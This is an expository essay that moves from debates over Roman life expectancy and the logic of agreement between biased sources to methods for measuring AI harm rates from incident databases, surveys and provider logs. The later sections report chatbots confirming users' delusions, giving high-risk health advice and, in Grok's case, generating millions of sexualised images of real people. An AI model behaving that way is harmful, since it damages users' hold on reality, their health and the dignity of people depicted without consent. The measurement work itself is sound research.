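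Scheidel's last objection is that mortality varied by region. Historians can see this without knowing anyone's exact age, because some tombstones record the date of death. According to Bagnall's 1997 review, Scheidel found from these dates that deaths in Rome rose sharply from July to October. In Egypt the peak came about two months earlier, and in Carthage deaths hardly varied with the seasons. The main diseases probably differed from place to place. A life expectancy estimate for two Egyptian districts may therefore be accurate and still tell us little about Gaul or Syria.

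Mortality apparently varied within Egypt as well. Bagnall's *An Urban Population from Roman Upper Egypt* describes a register from the census of AD 89, probably from Lykopolis, a city far south of the districts that produced most of the returns. It lists 256 people in 63 households. Adults over thirty are scarcer than in the other returns, and Bagnall thinks the city was poorer and probably had higher mortality. But the clerks recorded children haphazardly, many ages are rounded, and almost no old people appear, so the difference could partly reflect poor record-keeping.

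Bagnall accepts that the models may misrepresent ancient populations, especially infants. He replies that Scheidel has not shown which way the diseases together would shift the death rates, or offered a better model. He still considers the census data broadly consistent with a life expectancy of 22 to 25 years. This is a fair defence of using Model West as a working assumption, but historians still have not observed the infant death rate. If they don't know the direction of an error, they have reason to widen the range in both directions.

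Others have tried to build tables better suited to antiquity. *Ancient and early modern mortality* (Woods, 2006) presents two new sets of high-mortality tables that Woods considers more realistic for Greece and Rome. *Standard Life Tables for Western and Southern Europe* (Barbiera, Castiglioni and Dalla Zuanna, 2021) works directly from 17,107 skeletons in 75 ancient and medieval cemeteries. It had to leave out deaths before age five because communities often buried small children elsewhere.

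Barbiera and colleagues also relied partly on the older models for deaths in old age. Anthropologists had judged that only 11% of the people who died after thirty were over sixty. The researchers thought this unrealistic and replaced it with 30%, a share from the tables of Coale and Demeny and of Woods. At one sixth-century French cemetery, the change raised the number of people over sixty from 70 to 157 out of 987. The tables Barbiera and colleagues produced are useful for studying deaths between five and sixty, where most of the information comes from the skeletons, but they can't settle the dispute over life expectancy at birth.

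According to the review *Debating Roman Demography* (2002), Scheidel thinks historians need models to produce any figures at all, but recommends that they publish ranges instead of claiming a precise fit.

### How much infant mortality changes the answer

The life table that Frier has used for Rome is level 3 of Model West. In the version for women, 30.6% of newborns die in their first year, and those who reach their first birthday live another 34.9 years on average. Suppose the babies who die live for 0.3 of a year, or between three and four months. If *q* is the share who die in the first year, life expectancy at birth is

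(1 − *q*) × (1 + 34.9) + *q* × 0.3.

With *q* at 0.306, the survivors contribute 24.9 years and the babies who died contribute 0.1, which gives 25.0.

Suppose the evidence about everyone over the age of one is perfect, so 34.9 is certainly right and only the infant death rate is unknown. If 15% of babies die, life expectancy at birth is 0.85 × 35.9 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 30.6 years. If 35% die, it is 23.4. Uncertainty about a single year of life can move the answer from Frier's low twenties to above the top of Parkin's range.

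Several sources could agree exactly about adults without reducing this uncertainty. If tombstones, tax records and skeletons all gave a life expectancy of 34.9 years at age one, and historians added the model's infant death rate to each, all three estimates of life expectancy at birth would be 25.0 years. If only 15% of Roman babies died in their first year, all three would be 5.6 years too low.

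Children aged one to four are also poorly recorded, which widens the gap in the evidence. In Frier's table, 21.6% of one-year-olds die before their fifth birthday. If only 10% did, and 15% of babies died in their first year, life expectancy at birth would be about 35 years. If those figures were 30% and 35%, it would be about 21. These combinations are illustrations, but both keep the table's death rates after age five.

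### How many children women would have needed

Births provide a check on these figures that doesn't depend on the ages of the dead. A population survives only if each generation of women leaves enough daughters to replace it. In Frier's table, about 40 of every 100 newborn girls live to 27 or 28, roughly the middle of the childbearing years. To replace the original 100 girls, those 40 women need 100 daughters between them. Slightly more boys than girls are born, so they need about 205 children, or 5.1 each.

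The next table repeats both calculations for different levels of infant mortality, with the death rates after the first birthday unchanged.

| Girls who die in their first year | Life expectancy at birth | Children needed per woman |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30.6 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 28.8 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 27.0 | 4.7 |
| 30.6% (Frier's table) | 25.0 | 5.1 |
| 35% | 23.4 | 5.4 |

If adults died faster as well, women would need still more children, about 6.5 each at a life expectancy of 20. An Egyptian woman who stayed married throughout her fertile years would have had eight or nine. Bagnall notes that almost all women married, most of them by twenty, but that many lost their husbands to death or divorce while still fairly young and never remarried. The average across all women was therefore well below eight or nine, which makes a life expectancy much under 20 hard to sustain.

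The birth rate also limits how low life expectancy could have been. In a population of constant size, annual births per 1,000 people equal 1,000 divided by life expectancy at birth. A life expectancy of 25 requires 40 births per 1,000, one of 20 requires 50, and one of 15, the bottom of Durand's estimate for western towns, requires 67. Bagnall and Frier thought the Egyptian rate could have been as high as 54. Parkin objected that even a rate approaching 50 would be hard to sustain in the long term. Bagnall and Frier eventually preferred a rate in the low to middle forties, which Parkin found plausible. That rate corresponds to a life expectancy of about 22 to 24 years.

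Individual towns could fall below the limit because migrants from the countryside could replace the dead, and new settlements could also fall below it. American settlers in Liberia between 1820 and 1843 died so quickly after arriving that *Estimates of Life Expectancy in Various High Mortality Populations* gives a life expectancy of 2.2 years for women, counting every recorded death. The Roman Empire, with some 60 million people, could not have drawn in enough outsiders to make up for losses on a similar scale.

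Births are less useful for setting an upper limit. If women had 5.1 children each, as Frier's table requires, but only 15% of babies died in their first year, the population would grow by about 0.7% a year and double in less than a century. Scheidel considers long-term growth of about 0.15% plausible for the early empire, so that combination is very unlikely. Frier has suggested that high fertility and high mortality could sustain each other. As *Debating Roman Demography* summarises his argument, high birth rates push a population beyond its resources, and the resulting poverty raises death rates until growth stops. The review adds that no definitive evidence shows that large parts of the empire were in this condition.

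However, a population with a life expectancy of 30 would have grown little if women had only about four children each. Longer breastfeeding or fewer remarriages could have kept births that low. To rule this out, historians need to know how many children Roman women had, and the best evidence is again the Egyptian census. Bagnall pointed out in a 1997 review that the returns list only children who were still alive and still living with their parents. To estimate the number of births, historians must add back the children who died, which requires assuming a child death rate.

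## When agreement between biased sources is evidence

A premise of Frier's argument is that sources with unrelated faults would be unlikely to agree on a life expectancy in the low twenties unless it was roughly right. This reasoning is sound if the faults are unrelated, but sources that share some of their faults can agree closely and all be wrong.

### How a shared bias survives averaging

A source's estimate combines the truth with two kinds of error:

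estimate = truth + bias + noise.

A larger sample reduces only random error. Averaging several sources may also reduce bias, because an estimate that is too high can offset one that is too low.

Suppose a historian has several estimates of life expectancy, all from samples large enough to make noise negligible. The historian thinks each bias is as likely to be upward as downward, with a standard deviation of five years. How much averaging helps depends on the correlation between the biases, *ρ*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For *n* sources with biases of typical size *s*, the typical bias of the average is

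*s* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*).

If three sources have unrelated biases, their average has a typical bias of 5 × √(1/3) = 2.9 years, which is 42% less than that of a single source. If the biases have a correlation of 0.8, the typical bias is 5 × √(2.6/3) = 4.7 years, a reduction of 7%. Ten such sources would reduce it to 4.5 years, and a thousand would barely improve on that, because averaging cancels only the part of each bias that the sources don't share.

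A shared bias also makes the sources look more accurate than they are. Two estimates with unrelated biases of this size typically differ by about 7 years, but if the biases have a correlation of 0.8, the estimates typically differ by only about 3. A historian who calculated a margin of error from how closely the three correlated estimates agreed would get about 1.3 years, but their average is typically off by 4.7 years.

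Nobody knows how strongly the biases of the Roman sources are correlated, so historians can't use the formula to correct their figures. The formula still shows why historians' shared use of model life tables is a problem.

### How much agreement should change a belief

Suppose a historian thinks Roman life expectancy is equally likely to have been low or high. If it was low, each source has a 90% chance of indicating a low figure. If it was high, each source still has a 50% chance of doing so, because its bias can make lives look short. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, one low result raises the probability that life expectancy was low from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%.

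If three sources err independently and all give a low figure, the historian can multiply the probabilities of their results. The chance of three low results is 0.9³ = 0.729 if the truth is low and 0.5³ = 0.125 if it is high, so the probability that the truth is low rises to 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125), or 85%. If two of the sources merely copy the third, the probability stays at 64%, the same as with one source. The copying may be literal, as the compilers of Ulpian's table would have done if they took their figures from tombstones, but a single fault that determines all three results has the same effect.

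Researchers often can't tell whether their sources are independent or copies. If there is an even chance that they are all copies, three sources that agree raise the probability that life expectancy was low to 72%. Five raise it to 74%, but ten raise it only to 71%. The probability is lower with ten because independent sources would rarely all agree. Each has a one in ten chance of missing a low life expectancy, so all ten would indicate it only about 35% of the time. When ten such sources do agree, researchers therefore have reason to suspect that the sources share a fault.

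The multiplication is valid only if the sources are independent once the truth is fixed. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish this condition from the looser idea that evidence is independent if it depends on different materials, assumptions or theories. Tombstones and papyri are different materials, but they could still fail the stricter condition. Suppose a historian knew that Roman life expectancy was 35, and then learned that the tombstones implied 22. If that made a low figure from the papyri more likely, the two sources would not be independent as the calculation requires. Stegenga and Menon show that two pieces of evidence from different materials can even support a hypothesis less strongly together than one of them does alone.

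They doubt that sources ever have nothing in common, and they do not require it. Two microscopes may both depend on wave optics, but that theory is so well established that it is very unlikely to have caused errors in both. A shared assumption is a problem when there is a real chance that it is false.

### Different methods with the same mistake

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, gave the name robustness analysis to the search for results that stay the same across several independent methods. Researchers also have to work out when the agreement holds and explain any failures. Wimsatt compared this with reasoning in a single chain. An argument with three steps, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, has a 49% chance of failing. If three independent arguments each have a 20% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is less than 1%.

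Philosophers often cite the physicist Jean Perrin's work on Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. Several very different methods of measuring it agreed. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Stegenga and Menon quote, thought such agreement would be miraculous if matter did not consist of atoms and molecules.

The agreement among the Roman estimates is much less surprising, partly because life expectancy has a narrow range of plausible values. An estimate of Avogadro's number could have been wrong by a factor of a thousand, but few historians would take seriously a Roman life expectancy of 5 or 70. Three figures picked at random between 20 and 40 would all lie within five years of one another about 16% of the time.

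Wimsatt also warned that methods may only appear to be independent. His example was twelve mathematical models of group selection, in which natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. Nearly all the models implied that group selection should rarely matter. The biologist Michael Wade then tested it on flour beetles and found that it could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction.

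Wade re-examined the models and found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce. Every model made at least three of the five assumptions, so any two models shared at least one. Some of the biologists were sympathetic to group selection and others were sceptical, so a common wish to reject it is a poor explanation for the shared assumptions. Wimsatt blames a habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals. Using different researchers gives little protection against bias if they all learned to simplify the problem in the same way.

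Laboratory observations can mislead in the same way. Stegenga and Menon describe the mesosome, a structure that the biologist Fitz-James reported in bacteria in 1960. He saw it with light and electron microscopes in cells preserved by several techniques, and also in living bacteria treated with a special stain. Other researchers spent years trying to discover its function. Most scientists eventually concluded that it was an artefact, partly because of new methods of preserving bacteria.

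Philosophers disagree about what makes a new method different enough to be useful. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* rejects the usual formal definitions and proposes one based on explanation, in which a new method is useful if it can rule out a rival explanation for the results so far. For instance, commemorative customs could explain a shortage of old people on tombstones, but not a similar shortage in tax records such as the Egyptian census, so the census helps to rule out that explanation.

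Agreement between theoretical models is more controversial as evidence. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that one defence of it requires a kind of probabilistic independence that models can't have. Harris's *Robustness Reexamined* (2025) explores the limits of Schupbach's approach for models. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, say that the evidential value of such agreement is contested. These doubts matter less for records of actual people, but they still apply to estimates of Roman life expectancy, which combine records with models.

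### When more varied evidence gives weaker support

The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. In 2002 and 2003 the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed that this is not always true. In their model, an unreliable instrument gives random results, whether or not the hypothesis is true. If an instrument has a 10% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive result 20% of the time, two positive results from the same instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%, while two from separate instruments raise it only to 71%. The repeated result is evidence that the instrument is reliable, because an unreliable one would probably have given at least one negative.

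In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier reject the assumption that an unreliable instrument behaves randomly and instead model it as always erring in the same direction. If a faulty instrument has a 20% chance of being stuck on positive and an 80% chance of being stuck on negative, two positives from one instrument raise the probability to 61%. Two from separate instruments still raise it to 71%, so separate instruments are now better. Claveau and Grenier prove that, under their assumptions, sources with completely independent faults always give stronger support than sources with identical faults. Consistent error describes biased records better than random error does, since a second excavation of a cemetery where infant bones decay will not produce a representative sample either.

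Evidence can also vary in what it tests, and Claveau and Grenier find that this variety sometimes weakens the support for a hypothesis. One of their numerical examples can be read as a medical test. A patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. Each of two chemical markers appears in 33% of people with the disease and 1% of people without it. The laboratory has a 75% chance of being reliable and about an 8% chance of reporting every sample as positive. Otherwise it reports every sample as negative.

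A positive result for the first marker raises the probability of disease to 79%. If the laboratory tests that marker again and gets another positive, the probability doesn't change. If it instead reports a positive for the second marker, the probability falls to 67%. Only about one patient in nine with the disease has both markers, so positives for both raise the probability that the laboratory reports everything as positive, from 39% after the first marker to 67% after the second.

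The laboratory was probably reliable at the start, so it was not an especially weak source. In 28% of the combinations of values that the model allows, repeating a test gives stronger support than running a different one when a single source does all the testing. Some combinations may be much more common in practice than others, so the 28% is not a probability. Claveau and Grenier conclude that preferring varied evidence is a useful rule of thumb with exceptions. Their example gives researchers a reason to check a source more carefully when it produces two unlikely results in a row.

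### Biases in known directions

Researchers can learn more from agreement if they know which way each source errs. Suppose one estimate of life expectancy is 30 years and is certainly too high, while another is 24 and is certainly too low. The truth lies between them, so this method is called bracketing. The six-year gap is the sum of the two biases, so neither can be larger than six years. If the two estimates were almost equal, both biases would have to be small.

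If both estimates are too high, the true figure is below 24, but we can't tell how far below. The gap between the estimates is then the difference between their biases, which can be small even when both biases are large. For example, two estimates of exactly 24 could both be nine years too high. Gutierrez and colleagues point out that triangulation may not increase confidence at all if every bias is in the same direction and of similar size. In practice, researchers must also widen the limits to allow for noise.

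Epidemiologists use opposite biases to check their results. The European Food Safety Authority's *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence* describes a study of pesticides and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. The researchers compared lymphoma patients' past exposure with that of healthy people and of people with other cancers. The healthy people might have forgotten some of their exposure, which would make pesticides look more dangerous than they are. People with other cancers would probably remember better, but pesticides might have caused some of those cancers too, which would make the link to lymphoma look too weak. Both comparisons gave similar results, so neither bias can have been large. However, they could not reveal an error found only in the lymphoma patients' answers, because it would have affected both results equally.

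Lawlor and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whether breastfeeding makes children slimmer. Studies that follow children over time find that breastfed children have a lower body mass index (weight relative to height). But better-off mothers in Britain breastfeed more, so wealth could explain the difference. The researchers found no link in five poorer countries where better-off mothers don't breastfeed more. In Belarus, a trial randomly assigned some of 17,046 mothers to a programme that greatly increased breastfeeding, but their children were no slimmer at six or eleven. If the programme also encouraged other healthy habits, that would have made the children slimmer, so this bias can't explain the lack of an effect.

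Lawlor and colleagues also looked for associations with things that breastfeeding could not plausibly affect. In a British study, families of breastfed children were less likely to report pigeons getting into their homes, and this association was as strong as the one with obesity. Differences between the families probably explain both. The evidence on siblings was too imprecise to help, but the other approaches all suggested that breastfeeding has no meaningful effect on body mass index.

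Sources also have to measure the same thing. In another example from Lawlor and colleagues, genetic studies found a much larger reduction in heart disease from lower blood pressure than drug trials did, and studies of the general population fell in between. The likely biases would have produced the opposite order. A better explanation is that the genetic studies measured the effect of about 55 years of lower blood pressure, the population studies 13 years and the trials fewer than five. Estimates of different quantities can also agree by accident. For example, the average age on tombstones in the city of Rome agrees with life expectancy in Egypt.

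Historians can't yet set upper and lower bounds on Roman life expectancy. The Egyptian estimate of 22.5 years may be too high and the figure of about 21 from Ulpian's table may be too low, but faster population growth could reverse the first bias, and the unknown infant death rates could reverse either.

### Tests to apply before trusting agreement

Researchers have no standard formula for weighing agreement between biased sources. In the National Academies' workshop record, *Triangulation in Environmental Epidemiology for EPA Human Health Assessments* (2022), Lawlor acknowledged that triangulation needs a more formal method before epidemiologists can use it in practice. Researchers can still ask five questions to identify agreement that is weak evidence.

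1. **Do the sources share data, definitions or an interpretive model?** Lawlor and colleagues do not count several statistical analyses of one dataset as triangulation, because the same faulty measurements affect them all. *Triangulation in biomedical research* gives the example of a data source that misclassifies who has a disease, which can push several methods towards the same wrong answer. The Roman sources have mostly separate data, but historians interpret them with the same model life tables.

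2. **Does the researcher know the direction of each bias?** Many sources have several biases that pull in different directions, so the researcher needs to know their combined effect. If it could go either way, the source can't provide an upper or lower limit.

3. **Would the source have given a different answer if the truth had been different?** If a source has a 90% chance of indicating a low figure whether the truth is low or high, ten such results leave the odds exactly where they started. A very imprecise source is nearly as unhelpful, because its margin of error overlaps with almost any other estimate. Scheidel's test suggests that the small Egyptian sample has this weakness.

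4. **Did anyone choose the sources, or parts of them, after seeing the results?** Gutierrez and colleagues warn that triangulation gives researchers many analyses from which to pick the ones they like. Journals may add to the temptation. Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*, report that reviewers often hold back a paper until its authors find another line of evidence that agrees. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary approaches in advance. A historian who already knows what the tombstones say can't do that, but can publish the results for every reasonable range of ages instead of only the range that fits.

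5. **Does anything outside the sources limit the answer?** An outside limit is most useful when it doesn't depend on the assumption in dispute. For Rome, the number of children women can bear provides a lower limit of this kind, but not an upper one, because estimates of Roman births already assume a child death rate.

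## Choosing the harm to count and the denominator

The historians of Rome disagreed about the evidence, but they were all estimating life expectancy at birth. Researchers who study AI harm have not agreed on a quantity to estimate. They must first decide which harm to count, whom it affects, over what period, and what denominator to use.

### Three quantities in one count

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents mixes three things:

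recorded cases = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that reach the record.

Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, one conversation in 10,000 harms someone, and 1% of those harms reach an incident database. The database gains 10 cases. The next year people have three times as many conversations, and each is half as likely to do harm. Growing press interest brings 4% of the harms into the database, which gains 60 cases. The number of new cases has risen sixfold, but the number of harms has risen only by half, from 1,000 to 1,500.

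If the share reaching the record had stayed at 1%, the count would have risen from 10 to 15, in proportion to the true number. A constant reporting bias cancels out in a comparison between two years, which is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than absolute figures. But press interest in AI has varied considerably. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses Google search data to help separate a real change in risk from a surge in attention.

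The amount of use is often just as hard to find. Driverless cars are an exception, because records of their mileage exist. For deepfakes, the same paper uses the stars given to open-source projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to estimate how many copies of the software are in use. A star takes one click, so it may measure curiosity better than use. Counting the organisations that have adopted a system is no better. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes.

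### Writing down the question

Mengesha and colleagues keep these quantities apart by asking the analyst to complete a sentence: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity that exposes the subject to harm, R the risk event to count and T the timeframe. They modelled this template, called SORT, on one that doctors use to frame clinical questions. S and O together define the denominator, and R defines the numerator. The subject can be a conversation rather than a person, as in their question about chatbots and self-harm.

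A question can also be too narrow. Few database entries would fully match a question about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's assistance, while many others would match only partially because they concern adults or attempted suicides. Mengesha and colleagues suggest revising the question when partial matches greatly outnumber full ones.

The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure, using the best available of four tiers of evidence for each. Tier 1 is direct measurement, in which an authoritative source such as a crash register supplies the figure. In tier 2 the analyst combines several partial sources. In tier 3 experts give a plausible range because no public data support even a rough estimate. In tier 4 the analyst abstains because the experts can't agree or the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom. A range of 50 to 20,000 cases a year, for example,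 is too wide because the top is 400 times the bottom. The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result.

Mengesha and colleagues found no usable estimate of how many people American state and local police wrongly arrest each year because facial recognition misidentified them. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024. The main official figure on use was about 60,000 searches over several years, all by federal agencies. The two figures are four orders of magnitude apart, and the researchers left the question unclassified.

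Their denominator, the share of local jurisdictions whose police have facial recognition, was also weak. They estimated it at between 25% and 56% for 2025. Even an exact figure would not have helped much, because the question is about arrests, and police may run ten searches a year in one city and ten thousand in another.

The factor of 100 is a convention, and how much precision an analyst needs depends on the decision. A range of 10 to 10,000 wrongful arrests a year is precise enough for a regulator who would act on anything above five, but too wide to show whether the problem grew last year.

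### Messages, conversations, users, accounts and victims

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports the same kind of event as a share of weekly users and as a share of messages. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear among 0.07% of users in a given week and in 0.01% of messages. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures are 0.15% and 0.03%. The message rates are lower because even users who show these signs send many messages without them.

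The percentage is lower for messages than for people, but the absolute number is higher. Gizmodo calculated that the psychosis and mania figures amount to about 560,000 people a week and, at 18 billion messages a week, 1.8 million messages. That is about three messages per person, but if OpenAI rounded to the nearest hundredth of a percent, 0.01% could mean anything from 0.9 to 2.7 million messages.

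Even this rough conversion doesn't work for OpenAI's two figures for suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, because they count different events. The user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

The rate of harm also depends on whether one counts conversations or people. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, rate the safety of the replies in 15,555 conversations about health. About 22% of those conversations, or 1.7% of all the conversations the volunteers donated, contained a high-risk reply. But in each country, between 52% and 62% of the people who had asked about health had received at least one.

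The conversation rate alone doesn't determine the user rate. People who asked about health averaged about 21 conversations about it. If everyone had exactly 21, each with a 22% chance of a high-risk reply, more than 99% would have received one. The true share is far lower, so a minority of users must account for most of the conversations, or most of the risk, or both. The user rate also depends on the period the data cover. These histories go as far back as December 2022, and a single week of the same people's chats would have given a much lower rate.

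The number of offending accounts can be very different from the number of offenders. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of copying the abilities of its chatbot, Claude, by training their own models on its answers. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, so the count for this case could be three, 24,000 or 16 million, depending on whether the unit is companies, accounts or exchanges. One company, MiniMax, produced about four fifths of the exchanges. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it, so stricter enforcement could raise the number of offending accounts even if the number of offenders stayed the same.

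The number of abusive images can be very different from the number of victims. In January 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, according to The Independent. The longer period explains only part of the gap, since the daily averages are about 200,000 and 273,000. Neither estimate shows how many people appear in the images, because users may have made dozens of images of one woman and only one of another.

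Researchers usually have to count victims by asking them. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) reports household surveys in 11 countries, with about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each. UNICEF and its partners estimated that at least 1.2 million children had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some countries the share was one child in 25, which would be about 40 children in a sample of 1,000. With a sample that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 5% because of sampling error alone. The surveys also miss victims who don't know that a deepfake of them exists.

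### From weekly to yearly figures

Companies tend to publish weekly rates, while most other statistics on harm are annual. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users every week, and 0.1% of them, or 100,000 people, suffer some harm each week. The yearly total is 100,000 people if the same people suffer it every week, but 5.2 million (52 × 100,000) if it falls on new people each week.

The number of different people affected in a year is

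weekly number × 52 / average number of weeks in which each affected person suffers the harm.

If that average is four weeks, 1.3 million people are affected. The average is hard to guess because recurrence can vary widely between people. If half of each week's cases are the same 50,000 people all year and the other half are always new, the total is 50,000 + 52 × 50,000, or 2.65 million people, and the average is just under two weeks.

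The denominator also changes. Some people try the chatbot and leave, so more than 100 million use it over the year. If 260 million people use it and 1.3 million are affected, the yearly prevalence is 0.5%, five times the weekly figure. An outsider can only guess how often the same people are affected again, but a company can mostly account for this by counting each affected account only once over the year.

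### From attempt to harm

Analysts also have to decide how far along the path to harm an event must go before they count it. For misuse, the path has three links:

harm per conversation = P(attempt) × P(harmful output | attempt) × P(harm | harmful output).

The vertical bar means "given", so the second term is the chance that the system produces something harmful once a person has tried to obtain it. In the earlier scam example, 1,000 requests led to 100 messages and five victims. If those requests came from 2 million conversations, the three probabilities are 0.05%, 10% and 5%, which multiply to 2.5 harms per million conversations. For accidents, the first term is the chance of a risky request instead of an attempt, such as a parent's question about a dose of medicine.

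When one output can harm several people, the last link needs to be the average number of victims per output instead of a probability. For example, if a fraudster sends one message to 10,000 people and one in 1,000 of them pays, a single harmful output has ten victims.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a longer chain of factors for cyberattacks: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. Every step of an attack must work for it to succeed, so small improvements compound. If an attack has five steps and each works 80% of the time, 33% of attacks succeed. If AI raises each step to 90%, 59% do. Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts how much AI changes each factor. The experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers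 and attempts and the damage than about the probabilities.

No single source of AI evidence observes the whole chain.

| Source | Attempt or risky request | Harmful output | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | Yes, on the company's own service | Yes, if reviewers or software recognise it | Rarely |
| Red-team findings | No, because testers make the attempts | Yes, for the inputs they choose | No |
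| User reports | Only the user's own | Sometimes | Yes, if the person links it to AI |
| Incident databases | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, if someone publicises it |
| Surveys of victims | No | Rarely | Yes, if the victim knows of it |

Even harmful outputs can be hard to recognise without knowing the user. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had the model rate 5,657 of their conversations again, this time with a summary of what each user had disclosed in earlier chats. About a quarter of those it had first rated low-risk were now rated high-risk. Advice to lift heavy weights, for instance, is harmless to most people but dangerous to someone recovering from surgery. The Grok estimates have a similar gap, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate did not examine the original photographs or the requests and so could not tell whether the people shown had consented.

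Logs sometimes contain evidence of the final link. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. In 0.076% they found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, as when the chatbot confirms a delusion. In 0.048% they found signs that the user's view had been distorted, such as the user acting on a false belief. They consider the second figure a likely lower bound, because people who act on bad advice may not return to say so.

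Sharma and colleagues looked for these signs in conversations with moderate potential as well as severe, so 0.048% and 0.076% describe different groups. Dividing the first by the second gives 63%, but that is not the share of severe cases that led to harm. Each probability in the chain has to apply to the cases that passed the link before it. OpenAI similarly warns that its safety tests use conversations chosen because they are likely to produce bad replies, so the failure rate in those tests is not the rate for ordinary requests.

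### What a rate can't settle

Santoro uses hospitals to show how much the harm rate depends on the denominator. If a hospital records 20 harms to patients in a year, an analyst could divide them by the number of outputs the AI system produces, the number of clinical decisions it informs, or the number of patient encounters in which it is active.

| Denominator | Number in the year | Rate | Question it answers |
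|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | 1,000,000 | 2 per 100,000 | How often does harm follow an output? |
| AI-assisted decision | 40,000 | 5 per 10,000 | How often does harm follow a decision made with AI advice? |
| Patient encounter | 10,000 | 2 per 1,000 | How often does a patient come to harm when AI is in use? |

Santoro argues that each choice implies a different view of who is responsible. The rate per output concerns the system itself, but most outputs are produced in the background and never seen by a clinician. A supplier could halve this rate by doubling the number of outputs, without protecting any patients. The rate per encounter is the easiest to estimate, but it counts a visit in which AI did something trivial the same as one in which the diagnosis depended on it. The rate per decision is closest to the point where AI affects care, but most hospitals can't calculate it because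 their records don't show which decisions AI informed.

An average can also hide large differences between patients. If 90% of decisions carry a risk of 4 per 10,000 and the other 10% carry a risk of 14 per 10,000, the overall rate is still 5 per 10,000. Santoro therefore wants hospitals to break the denominator down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care.

Even a precise rate for every group would not show that AI caused the harm. Suppose 1 in 10,000 decisions about easy cases leads to harm, and 9 in 10,000 about hard cases, whether or not the clinician uses AI. If half of the AI-assisted decisions are about hard cases but only an eighth of the unassisted ones are, the harm rates are 5 per 10,000 with AI and 2 per 10,000 without it. The system would look two and a half times as dangerous as unassisted care, even though it had no effect. If clinicians instead used AI mainly for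 easy cases, a harmful system could look safe. A hospital could separate the system's effect from the difficulty of the cases by randomly assigning similar cases to clinicians with and without it.

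## Estimating from provider logs

An AI company can draw a random sample from its records, which no historian of Rome could do. Romans entered the surviving record because a family could pay a stonemason or a papyrus ended up in dry sand, and nobody knows how likely a given household was to leave a trace. A company can give every stored conversation the same chance of selection, so a sample differs from the full set of logs only by luck. The main remaining errors come from conversations the company doesn't store or leaves out, and from mistakes in labelling the rest.

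### Drawing and labelling the sample

Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a week, and the company wants to know in how many of them the user shows signs of planning suicide. It draws one million conversations at random. Its staff could not read that many, so it runs a classifier, usually another language model with written instructions, to label each one. The classifier flags 2,000 conversations, or 0.20%. Reviewers check some of the labels by hand, and the company corrects the rate for the mistakes they find, then multiplies the corrected rate by 100 million.

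Chance adds little error in a sample this large. For a rare event, the margin of error is about 2/√*k* of the estimate, where *k* is the number of cases in the sample. With 2,000 flagged conversations, the margin is 4.5% of the estimate. A sample of 10,000 conversations would contain only about 20 flagged ones, and the margin would be 45%.

Even a million conversations may be too few to reveal the rarest failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. They suggest oversampling the conversations in which failures are most likely and then correcting for the imbalance. For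 example, a company could select conversations that mention self-harm at ten times the normal rate and give each one a tenth of the normal weight.

A random sample also represents only the period it comes from. For the typical kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate varied more during the life of a single model than between one model and the next. OpenAI was adjusting the models' instructions during that time, which may explain some of the variation, but an estimate from one week could still differ noticeably from the yearly average.

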